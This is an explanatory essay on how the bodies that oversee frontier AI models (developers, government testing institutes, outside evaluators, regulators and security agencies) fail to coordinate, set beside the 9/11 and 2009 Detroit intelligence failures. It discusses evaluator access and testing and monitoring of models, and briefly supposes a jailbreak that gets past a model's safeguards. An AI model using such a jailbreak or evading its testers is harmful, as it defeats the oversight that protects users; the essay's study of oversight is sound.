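# Coordination failures among AI oversight bodies

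## Who oversees an AI system, and how overseers fail to coordinate

AI oversight means testing, monitoring, investigating or restricting AI systems. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually has several overseers: the company that built it, government testing institutes, private evaluators, regulators in the countries where people use it, and security agencies. Coordination fails when these bodies do not tell each other what they know or are doing, and so repeat work, leave a risk unattended or damage one another's efforts. Intelligence and police agencies have had the same problem for much longer.

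### Five kinds of oversight body

A developer's own safety staff can see nearly everything, including the model itself, its safeguards, its training data and the logs of what users typed. Their company can change a model or hold it back, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that several developers have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. Management decides whether to follow the safety staff's advice and largely controls what information outsiders receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of the developer Anthropic under which the board receives the full capability report, a US government body is notified if a model needs stronger protection than a set standard, and the public receives key information without the sensitive details. The policy did not require anyone outside the company to repeat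 the tests.

Government testing institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. The two most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The US government renamed CAISI in 2026 and now abbreviates it CAISSI. These institutes can examine models very closely. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

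Neither institute can require any of this. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) found in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee UK AISI early access to models, news of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Access can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the developer. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British testers, and access took 17 days to return, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The British government has since proposed a legal power to inspect AI companies and test their products. Smith (2026) describes this power as very broad in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.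 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said that it keeps its methods confidential because people who knew them could manipulate the results, and that it publishes only a selection of its findings.

Outside evaluators are private or non-profit organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess a developer's models or safety claims using whatever access the developer grants. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into black-box (sending queries and reading the answers), grey-box (a partial view of the model's internal workings) and white-box (full access, including the freedom to retrain the model). They report that evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet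 4.5. Logs and training data are even harder to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists them among the extra materials that high-stakes questions may call for, and notes that in practice the developer decides what access third parties get. Evaluators cannot compel a developer to do anything, but they can turn down the job or, if their non-disclosure agreement allows, publish their doubts.

Regulators do have legal force. The EU's AI Office, for example, can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. California requires developers of frontier models to report certain incidents, although Rost points out that the law gives nobody authority over the models' release. Many other regulators cover only one aspect of AI, such as data protection, finance or online content, and they tend to see the product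 in use rather than the underlying model. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined four regimes and concluded that others in the supply chain, such as the developer, hold much of the knowledge regulators expect a regulated firm to have. Regulators often cannot share the information they do obtain. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive.

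Security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, hold classified information about which hostile groups are active, what they are trying to build, and which weaknesses they know about, so these agencies can disclose less of what they know than any other overseer. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that only governments can run national-security evaluations because the work requires such knowledge. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models have enough hacking ability to fall under a voluntary testing scheme. The order creates no licensing requirement, but the government still has some power over AI companies. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend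 access to one model, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

So the developer has the user logs, the security agencies have the threat information, and normally nobody has both.

### Duplication, blind spots and interference

Imagine a model called Heron.

Duplication occurs when two or more bodies do the same work, or demand the same work of a developer, without using each other's results. For example, two institutes each spend the week before Heron's release asking it the same virology questions, and neither sees the other's scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some companies, including Google DeepMind, do not usually say which third parties they work with, so an evaluator may not know whose results to ask for. Repeating a test to check an earlier result is not duplication in this sense, and is often a good idea.

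Interference means that one body's action spoils another's test, investigation or source, even though both may have done their own jobs well. For example, a regulator orders Heron's developer to close a batch of accounts, and the police lose track of a fraud ring they were following through those accounts.

A blind spot is a risk that nobody acts on, and it can come about in three quite different ways.

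Sometimes no oversight body checks for a problem. Heron, for example, might give dangerous advice in Swahili while every body that tests it works in English. Real gaps like this result from limited staff and limited remits. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, and Rost notes that bias and discrimination dropped out of the institute's scope when it became a "security" institute a year later. Another body may or may not take up such subjects.

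Sometimes the evidence is split between organizations. Heron's developer notices an anonymous user asking odd questions about water pumps, and a security agency knows that some group is interested in a waterworks, but neither has enough to act on. Reed and colleagues describe the same pattern among companies. Developers know how their models tend to fail, customers know how they will use the models, and commercial confidentiality helps keep each side from learning what the other knows.

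Sometimes each overseer expects another to act. Three bodies know of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that works on Heron, and each assumes that another has told the developer. In practice, a developer's managers could easily take an uneventful round of government testing as reassurance, even though the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) stresses that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Roles in an emergency are also unsettled. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were still working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

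These three failures need different remedies. Sharing files helps when the evidence is scattered among overseers, but not when there is no evidence to share. When everyone already knows about the problem, someone needs to be assigned to deal with it.

### Avoiding a collision without opening the files

Deconfliction means checking, before or during an operation, whether another body is working on the same target, so that the two do not interfere with each other. The armed forces use the word for keeping aircraft out of each other's way. It now appears in AI policy too. Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", though it does not define deconfliction. A clearinghouse is a central office that takes in reports from many bodies and passes them on.

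In the simplest arrangement, an evaluator who plans to test Heron's safeguards by posing as a terrorist first enters the account name and dates in a shared register. If the police have already entered that account, the register gives each side the other's phone number. This kind of register, called a pointer index, holds no case files. The two officials can decide how much to tell each other, and it might be enough for one to ask the other to wait until Friday.

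Full information sharing, in which overseers open their files to each other, carries more risk than sharing only a list of accounts and dates. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A list is much less worth stealing, but each entry still reveals that somebody is interested in the account, and for an intelligence agency that may be the most sensitive fact of all.

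Deconfliction is also more limited. It guards against interference and can catch some duplication, but it connects scattered evidence only if two bodies happen to register the same thing. In the waterworks example, the developer would have entered an anonymous user and the agency a group, so the register would have shown no match.

### Why oversight bodies keep quiet

Most failures to share information among overseers have ordinary causes. Secrecy law can make it a crime to pass classified information to someone without a security clearance, and many people who work for evaluators and regulators don't have one. Secrecy can also keep information from developers. Under Executive Order 14409, the government shares its classified assessments of a model's hacking ability with developers only "as appropriate".

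Commercial confidentiality covers much of the rest. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think leaks are unlikely and can be managed with measures such as temporary accounts and audit trails, but a company with billions at stake will still want a non-disclosure agreement. The US government's early access also comes with non-disclosure terms.

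Privacy law protects user logs, in which people discuss their illnesses and marriages, so a developer needs a legal ground for sharing them. Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, which gives company lawyers reason to worry when rival developers share information, especially if they discuss delaying a release. Sharing information across borders adds another difficulty. *AI Safety Institutes* points to the different legal mandates of national bodies, and a developer might hesitate to tell a friendly testing institute in one country something that could reach a regulator in another with the power to fine the developer.

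Overseers may also withhold information to protect their sources. An agency that warns a developer about a particular user may reveal that it has an informant or an intercept, and it may never get another. Testers have a milder version of this problem, because secret test questions lose their value once developers can train on them.

Rivalry is a less respectable motive, and officials seldom put it in writing, so it is hard to judge how much it matters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention that UK AISI faces "growing competition from other public bodies and US nonprofits". A body has some reason not to share what it finds if its standing depends on seeing new models first.

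The wish to stay independent is a stronger reason not to coordinate. A tester who reads the developer's results first may check only what the developer checked, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that private auditors do poor work when they share a conflict of interest with the company they audit. Government testers can lose their independence too. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to two White House officials (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later, ABC News described concerns about the centre's independence and reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Bringing testers and policymakers closer together probably makes coordination easier, but it also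 gives policymakers more opportunity to pressure the testers.

### Several overseers on purpose

Having many overseers is often a deliberate choice. The AI Safety Institute called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight", there to check models that developers had already tested. The EU's AI Act spreads the work across an AI Office, a board, a scientific panel, an advisory forum and at least 27 national authorities, and Rost counts this as a strength, since others may compensate if one national authority fails. (Most of these bodies were not yet operating in early 2026, so nobody had seen the backup work.)

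There is also a case for dividing the work. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests that require access to the model's internals, where the information is most sensitive, and that private firms run black-box tests under public supervision. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders bring different expertise and methods, which can expose problems a developer's own staff have missed.

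US courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost writes that states choose and supervise these tools separately, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. But no body monitors the tools across states, and the states do not share data on how well the tools perform. Separate oversight is worth these drawbacks only to the extent that the overseers would make different mistakes.

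### Why compare them with intelligence agencies

Coordination failures are hard to study from outside because the bodies that kept quiet hold the evidence. When the failure involves AI, the public may never learn of it. Rost notes, for example, that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament when a developer refuses UK AISI early access to a model. Accounts of the AI cases therefore rely heavily on press reports, company statements and whatever governments choose to release.

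After several of the worst intelligence failures, by contrast, official investigators read the agencies' internal records, questioned the officers involved and worked out who had known what, and when. The best-known inquiry, into the attacks of September 11, 2001, traced the missed connections almost message by message. Investigators had hindsight, which makes a crucial message look more obvious than it did on the day it arrived. The agencies also belonged mostly to one government, whereas the overseers of an AI model include private firms and foreign states. Even so, no inquiry into AI oversight has yet had that kind of access to records and staff.

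## The September 11 attacks and the agencies that held separate pieces

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. US officials had noticed two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, about twenty months earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted messages about them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence abroad, had followed Mihdhar to Malaysia and knew he had a US visa. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which was responsible for finding such men once they arrived, did not start looking until late August 2001.

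Two official inquiries later worked out who had known what. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2002, examined the whole government, and the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI.

### The trail from Kuala Lumpur

In late 1999 NSA analysts studied communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and learned that several men planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur in early January. They had first names for three: Nawaf, Salem and Khalid. A CIA officer who read the reports guessed that "something more nefarious" was afoot, according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004).

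*Three 9/11 Hijackers*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, concludes that a search of the NSA's own database would quickly have identified Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi. The State Department could then have found his US visa, which its Jeddah office had issued at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. But the NSA's managers thought their job was to answer requests, and no request came. CIA headquarters searched its own database for the names, found nothing and looked no further. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit later told the Commission that he was unsure whether he had the authority to order an NSA search.

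CIA officials identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar, photocopied his Saudi passport with the US visa in it, and followed him to Kuala Lumpur, where he arrived on January 5, 2000. That day CIA headquarters told its posts abroad that the FBI had received his travel documents, but the Commission's staff found that the evidence did not support this. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), an FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a report to pass the visa information to the FBI. A CIA colleague, on a supervisor's instructions, told him to hold it, and nobody ever sent it.

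FBI leaders knew an operation was under way. The CIA briefed the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and promised to tell the Bureau if the case became relevant to it. Other FBI employees heard about Mihdhar in conversation with CIA staff, but nobody recorded the information where colleagues could find it.

The FBI had people working inside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center. CIA employees believed that at least one of them was there to make sure that relevant information reached the FBI. The FBI officers did not think this was their job and did not search CIA cables for such information. The Justice Department inspector general found that the two agencies had no written agreement about what these officers were supposed to do, so each side had some reason to think the other was passing the information on.

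On January 8 Mihdhar and two companions took a short flight to Bangkok. CIA officers there got the news too late to follow them from the airport. On January 12 the head of the al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, and on January 14 he reported that officials were still tracking the men. The Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them. Hazmi and Mihdhar flew to Los Angeles on January 15.

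The CIA learned about Hazmi's flight in early March, when its Bangkok office answered a question from Kuala Lumpur. Several people in the al-Qaeda unit opened the cable. The officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, and nobody told the FBI or put either man on TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists.

### From San Diego to the search of August 2001

The two men settled in San Diego, where they had dealings with an FBI informant from May 2000. The FBI did not know that they mattered because it did not have the CIA's information. Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June.

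That October al-Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole*, an American warship visiting Yemen, and killed 17 sailors. FBI agents investigating the attack were looking for one of its planners, known as Khallad. In January 2001 a source whom the CIA and FBI shared said he was 90 percent sure that one of the photographs from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad. Mihdhar had therefore met one of the bombing's planners.

The FBI's main *Cole* investigators did not learn of the identification until after September 11. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the FBI agent and the CIA officer who met the source were friends, but the agent did not speak the source's languages, meetings had to be short, and the CIA officer usually did not stop to translate. The agent later received the reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in internal CIA cables,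 which he could not see. The inspector general found that experienced FBI agents often did not realise the CIA kept this second set of reports.

In May 2001, as warnings of an attack multiplied, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the old cables. He saw that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but he was thinking about Malaysia and did not raise with his FBI counterpart the possibility that the two men were in the United States.

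The meeting that most resembles a pure failure to share information took place in New York on June 11. An FBI analyst, "Jane", and a CIA analyst, "Dave", showed the *Cole* agents three photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and why the men in them had been followed.

"Jane" knew little except what she had read in some NSA reports, which carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, and she did not mention them. "Dave" knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad, but nobody asked him directly and he volunteered nothing. He later said that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, while "Jane" said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar got a new US visa, and he landed in New York on July 4.

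Meanwhile "John" had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst working at the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on July 24, and on August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and immediately recognized its significance. The next day, the immigration service confirmed that Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and both names went onto the watchlist on August 24.

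"Jane" took charge of the search inside the United States. She wanted the New York office to start as soon as possible but marked her request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. When an experienced *Cole* agent asked to join, she told him he could not because he worked on criminal cases. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form, and on September 11 he sent a request for help to Los Angeles.

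### The wall

"Jane" was applying what FBI agents called "the wall", their name for restrictions on contact between intelligence and criminal investigations. She and much of the Bureau had misunderstood these restrictions.

The wall grew out of worries about abuse. Under J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI had spied on political figures and dissidents, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to regulate intelligence surveillance inside the country. For an ordinary criminal warrant, investigators need probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. Under FISA, they must instead show a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Prosecutors might be tempted to use FISA to build criminal cases when they couldn't get an ordinary warrant. Judges therefore asked whether foreign intelligence had been the "primary purpose" of the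 surveillance, and could throw out the evidence if it had not.

In 1994 a Justice Department lawyer, Richard Scruggs, became concerned that FBI agents had talked to prosecutors too much while investigating Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. He proposed what he called a "Chinese Wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations, with his office deciding when agents could consult prosecutors. The department rejected that part of his plan.

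The procedures that Attorney General Janet Reno signed in July 1995 were milder. The FBI had to tell the department's Criminal Division when it found signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise the FBI on keeping a future prosecution possible, but could not direct the surveillance. The procedures did not restrict what FBI agents could tell each other.

In practice Scruggs's office became the gatekeeper anyway. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant applications to the court if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". According to the 9/11 Commission, agents came to believe that they could not share any FISA material with criminal investigators, and then that they could not share any intelligence at all. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that officials were ignoring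 the duty to share. A working group considered having Reno reaffirm her procedures, but decided against a memo that would only repeat what she had already ordered.

Some of the caution had a better basis. The procedures suited spy cases, in which an intelligence investigation normally came first and a prosecution followed. Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, had been under indictment since 1998 and was still planning attacks, so both kinds of investigation had to run at once. The FISA court also discovered many errors in the FBI's applications, including false statements about parallel criminal cases. In 2000 it barred anyone from passing material from Bin Laden warrants to criminal investigators without its permission, and it made everyone who saw the material sign a form acknowledging the restrictions. In *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study for the Commission, Grewe (2004)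 describes how FBI staff also began applying these limits to unrelated cases.

The NSA's warnings began during the alert before New Year 2000, when Reno required them on a small number of reports that might have derived from FISA surveillance. NSA staff found it too much trouble to work out which reports these were, so they put the warning on every report about Bin Laden, and later on all counterterrorism reports. Anyone who wanted to share a report could ask for permission.

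Grewe reviewed the 2001 episodes and concluded that the 1995 procedures had not applied to the information about Mihdhar and Hazmi. The procedures governed what the FBI collected in its own intelligence investigations, and this information came from the NSA, the CIA, the State Department and the immigration service. At the June meeting, "Jane" needed permission to disclose the NSA reports but had not asked for it. "Dave" could have told the agents everything without breaching the 1995 procedures. By late August "Jane" had requested and received permission, but she did not tell the *Cole* agent. He could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case.

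The Justice Department inspector general gave the wall a larger role, but also referred to "beliefs about what the wall required". The accounts are compatible. The misunderstanding kept the best investigators out of the August search, and it probably had so strong an effect because agents risked their careers by sharing too much and faced no obvious risk if they shared too little.

### The changes of 2001 to 2004

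Congress dealt with the wall first. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 allowed surveillance under FISA if foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose", so prosecution could also be an important aim. Agents and prosecutors would no longer have to stay apart to prove that intelligence was the main purpose. Other parts of the act let criminal investigators share evidence from grand juries and wiretaps with intelligence officers.

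In May 2002 the FISA court rejected key parts of the Justice Department's new sharing rules, and the department appealed to a special review court that had never sat before. That November the review court ruled for the department. It held that the original 1978 law had not required the wall, and that agents could consult prosecutors freely as long as the government had a genuine intelligence purpose beyond the prosecution. The ruling removed most of the legal reason for the wall, but also some of the protection the wall had offered against misuse of the easier warrant. The FBI also stopped using different case numbers for criminal and intelligence investigations of terrorism.

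Grewe thought it unclear whether real reform had been possible before the attacks. Reno twice refused to approve looser rules in 2000 because her staff did not agree unanimously. Supporters of reform also feared an appeal because one judge on the review court had expressed doubts that FISA was constitutional.

The Commission wanted to go further and change who ran intelligence. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to coordinate them. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004.

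The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies. Until then the head of the CIA had also done this job, with little control over the other agencies' money. In December 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, had written in a memo that "We are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no effort spared. The head of the NSA thought the memo applied to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. The new director would not also run the CIA, and would prepare a single intelligence budget and have some power to move funds and staff. But the NSA and other large agencies stayed inside the Defense Department, so the new director still had to negotiate with the defense secretary.

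The National Counterterrorism Center came closest to filling the attending physician's role. It brought together analysts from different agencies, who had access to their home agencies' databases, and it kept the central register of known and suspected terrorists. It could also plan operations across the government and assign tasks, but Congress did not let it command the agencies that carried them out. If it had existed in January 2000, someone there would have been responsible for asking every agency about "Nawaf". In 2009, though, its analysts did not connect important reports they had access to about a man who took a bomb onto an airliner.

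The Information Sharing Environment linked existing databases under common rules, from federal agencies down to local police. A program manager was supposed to get the agencies to adopt compatible systems, with privacy safeguards, so that officers could search each other's files without a central database. Officers can only find what agencies put into such a system. When "Jane" searched an existing intelligence network for the Kuala Lumpur meeting, she found the NSA's reports but not the CIA's, because the CIA had never circulated them.

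The inspector general proposed smaller, cheaper changes: writing down the duties of officers on loan, teaching FBI staff how the CIA reports its intelligence, and setting rules for recording what people learn in informal briefings. He also found that one New York squad of as many as 25 people had shared a single secure telephone. His proposals would have addressed several of the failures in this case more directly than a new director could.

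### Would sharing have stopped the attacks?

The Commission thought the attacks would probably have gone ahead even if the CIA had put both men on the TIPOFF watchlist in January 2000 and border officers had turned them away. Neither man was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had found ways around the problem when other operatives failed to enter the United States. Once the men were in the country, TIPOFF would not have kept them off a plane either, because the aviation authority kept a separate no-fly list.

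Letting them in and watching them might have achieved more. In December 2000 the pilot Hani Hanjour joined Hazmi, and the two later drove to Virginia, where they met hijackers from another team. Surveillance could have led the FBI to much of the plot. But the FBI would have had to follow suspected terrorists for more than a year without losing them, and the Commission acknowledged that intelligence officials might not have trusted it to do that.

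By late August 2001 there was little time left. The Commission believed that a bigger and better search might have found the men, who were using their real names, but that investigators would have needed luck. It rejected some FBI witnesses' argument that agents who found Mihdhar could only have followed him onto the plane. Agents could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and their detention might have derailed the plan. Sharing information would therefore have given the government several decent chances to stop the plot, the best of them early, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would have succeeded.

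The Commission listed ten missed opportunities. Five were the CIA's failures to:

- watchlist Mihdhar or tell the FBI about his visa in January 2000
- plan how to follow him and his companions beyond Kuala Lumpur
- watchlist Hazmi or report his flight in March 2000
- tell the FBI in January 2001 that the source had recognised Khallad
- pass on what "John" found that May

The sixth was the June meeting, and the seventh was the FBI's feeble search in August. The other three also date from August 2001, and they make the failure look like more than agencies not sharing information with each other.

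The first of these concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, whom immigration officers arrested in Minnesota after he aroused suspicion at a flight school. Local FBI agents suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought they could not connect him to a foreign power, as FISA required. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with investigators, could have helped make the connection. After the attacks, he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. The CIA knew about the arrest. Tenet received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" on August 23, but he considered it an FBI matter and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director did not hear about Moussaoui, or about the search for Mihdhar, until September 11.

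The CIA also failed to connect separate pieces of its own information about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the attacks. In June 2001 it reported that he was sending people to the United States. In late August it learned that his nickname was Mukhtar, a name that had already appeared in its reports about terrorist planning. Neither the CIA nor the FBI connected Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui with the summer's warnings of an imminent attack.

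A list like this is easy to compile afterwards. Officials received hundreds of reports, most of which led nowhere, and in 2001 most of the threats seemed to point overseas. The Commission's staff took this objection seriously but thought it did not excuse what happened in January 2000. Al-Qaeda was then the government's top security concern, and analysts had told the Commission's staff that the sources behind the Kuala Lumpur reports were among the best they had. This judgment seems right for the first days of the case but less convincing for the March cable, which arrived after the New Year alert, when counterterrorism staff were worn out. The head of the Counterterrorist Center recalled that the operation had seemed "interesting, but not heavy water yet".

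The New Year alert is the Commission's best evidence that agencies could share information. For a few weeks in December 1999, FBI officials briefed other agencies in person, and warnings reached local police and airport managers. But the alert is weak evidence that sharing information stops attacks. The main success during the alert was the arrest of Ressam, who was bringing explosives from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport. The customs inspector who picked him out credited her training and experience, and the Commission concluded that the national alert had apparently played no role.

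Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, made a broader objection in the *New York Times* in August 2004 and in later books. He admired the Commission's history of the plot but thought its proposed reorganisation did not follow from it. He argued that surprise attacks often succeed because each possible attack looks unlikely in advance and no country can guard against them all. He also thought a more centralised system might slow the delivery of intelligence to the president and reduce healthy competition between analysts. He did want a domestic intelligence service separate from the FBI, because he doubted that an organisation built around arrests would ever be good at intelligence.

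Amy Zegart, a political scientist, put more blame on the agencies than Posner did. In *Spying Blind* she argued that the CIA and FBI had failed to adapt after the Cold War, although studies between 1991 and 2001 had identified many of their weaknesses. She attributed this to the agencies' entrenched habits, to politicians with little to gain from reforming them, and to a system of government that makes large reforms difficult. On this view, a new director could help only if the agencies also changed their hiring, promotion and daily work.

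The Hazmi and Mihdhar case gives Zegart considerable support. The CIA and FBI had already exchanged staff, and on June 11 their analysts sat in the same room as the agents who needed the information. The agencies still lacked a clear duty to share it and a person in charge of the case. Posner is right that reorganisation does not automatically provide either, although the counterterrorism center was at least an attempt to put someone in charge.

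Later evidence also suggests that the FBI's working habits changed more slowly than its structures. Hoffman, Meese and Roemer (2015), in *The FBI*, reviewed the Bureau's progress for Congress. They credited it with new intelligence structures and useful staff exchanges with the National Counterterrorism Center, but found a "significant gap" between the principles of its intelligence programmes and their effectiveness. Analysts now worked alongside agents in the field, but still spent more effort on individual cases than on the wider threat.

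## The 2009 airliner bomb: a failure after information was shared

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. The explosive hidden in his underwear caught fire but did not detonate. The fire injured him and two other passengers, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), had prepared him for the attack.

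By then the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress had created to bring terrorism intelligence together, was five years old. In 2001 the FBI's analysts had searched for reports that the CIA had never circulated. This time analysts at both the NCTC and the CIA could search the databases that held the important reports, but nobody connected the reports to each other.

### What the government knew by Christmas

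On November 18 Abdulmutallab's father, a prominent banker, went to the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria. He told officials that his son might have come under the influence of extremists and was planning to go to Yemen. The White House review of January 2010 concluded that analysts could not have predicted the attack from this warning alone, but that it gave them a chance to make sense of earlier fragments of intelligence.

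Some of those fragments came from intercepted communications. The White House left the details out of its public summary, but the New York Times reported within a week of the attack that the NSA had overheard AQAP leaders discussing a plot that involved an unnamed Nigerian. Other reports partly identified Abdulmutallab. So the government had his full name from his worried father and, separately, intelligence about a plot involving a Nigerian. Most of the fragments arrived between mid-October and late December.

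The embassy's warning went into a watchlisting system with several stages. The NCTC's central register of suspected terrorists, TIDE, held about half a million names at the time. Being in TIDE does not stop anyone from flying. Officials have to nominate a person for a smaller watchlist, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI leads, reviews the nomination. Two shorter lists for airports come from that watchlist. People on the Selectee List get extra screening, and people on the No Fly List cannot board.

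Each step up required more "derogatory information", meaning evidence that ties a person to terrorism. Embassy officials had recommended the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and in the NCTC's watchlisting office decided that the father's account was enough for TIDE but not for any of the watchlists. With the intercepts added, the evidence might have been enough, but the watchlisting office's standard practice was to process the information it received, not to search for more.

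Abdulmutallab also had a valid US visa. When the State Department checked, someone misspelled his name, so the search found nothing and officials initially believed he had no visa. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), a search that allowed for near matches, or one using his passport number, would probably have found the visa.

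The White House thought that officials would have revoked the visa only if he had already been on a watchlist. The Senate committee disagreed. The State Department had its own power to revoke visas, and its consular staff knew that embassy colleagues suspected him of "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists". But the department waited for the intelligence agencies' verdict, the watchlisting office waited for a stronger file, and the analysts who could have strengthened it were working on something else.

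### The Senate's fourteen points of failure

The committee approved its full report in March 2010 and published an unclassified summary in May. It listed fourteen points of failure, many of them small.

Four of the failures concerned searches. Two were the visa search and the watchlisting office's failure to do any research. In the third, a regional division at CIA headquarters did not search databases that held related reports. The CIA had given this division the job without adequate search tools. In the fourth, the CIA's Counterterrorism Center searched the right database, but its search on the name was too limited and missed the key reports.

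At three other points, reports did not reach people who could have used them. The CIA distributed some reports inconsistently among its own offices, and it did not distribute one important report until after the attack. Staff absences may have caused that delay, since the committee advised that urgent work should not stop when staff go on temporary assignments. At the FBI, an incorrectly configured computer profile prevented a counterterrorism analyst from opening relevant reports already in the Bureau's systems.

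Three more points were failures of analysis. CIA and NCTC analysts each had the material but did not connect it. Analysts also failed to link the reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab or to make sure others received them.

Two of the failures came from rules. Officials read the watchlisting standard so rigidly that they did not think they could give extra weight to a recommendation from the field. The NSA did not nominate people for TIDE when it had only partial identifying details, even though an intercept may provide only a partial name.

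The last two concerned priorities. The NSA did not pursue all its opportunities to collect more information, and analysts across the agencies focused on AQAP's threat to Americans in Yemen, which looked imminent, rather than on a possible attack in the United States.

Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that this was not a failure to share information. The White House review reached the same conclusion, as did the two men who had led the 9/11 Commission, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). But the Senate committee's leaders, Feinstein and Bond, said after a closed hearing that some CIA material and intercepts "never reached the proper places".

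Both accounts have some merit. The CIA and the NCTC, which were mainly responsible for analysing such threats, had access to everything important, so more sharing would not have helped them. But the committee thought that Yemen specialists elsewhere in government might have made the connection if the CIA had sent out its delayed report.

The committee also acknowledged that the connection looked easier to make in hindsight than it was at the time. Intelligence officials repeatedly told it that these reports were among thousands and that other threats seemed more pressing. The White House claimed only that the government could "potentially" have disrupted the plot.

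### A lead without an owner

If an NCTC analyst had noticed in early December that the banker's son might be the Nigerian in the intercepts, following up on that hunch would have taken several days of searching, which was nobody's job. The Senate committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat.

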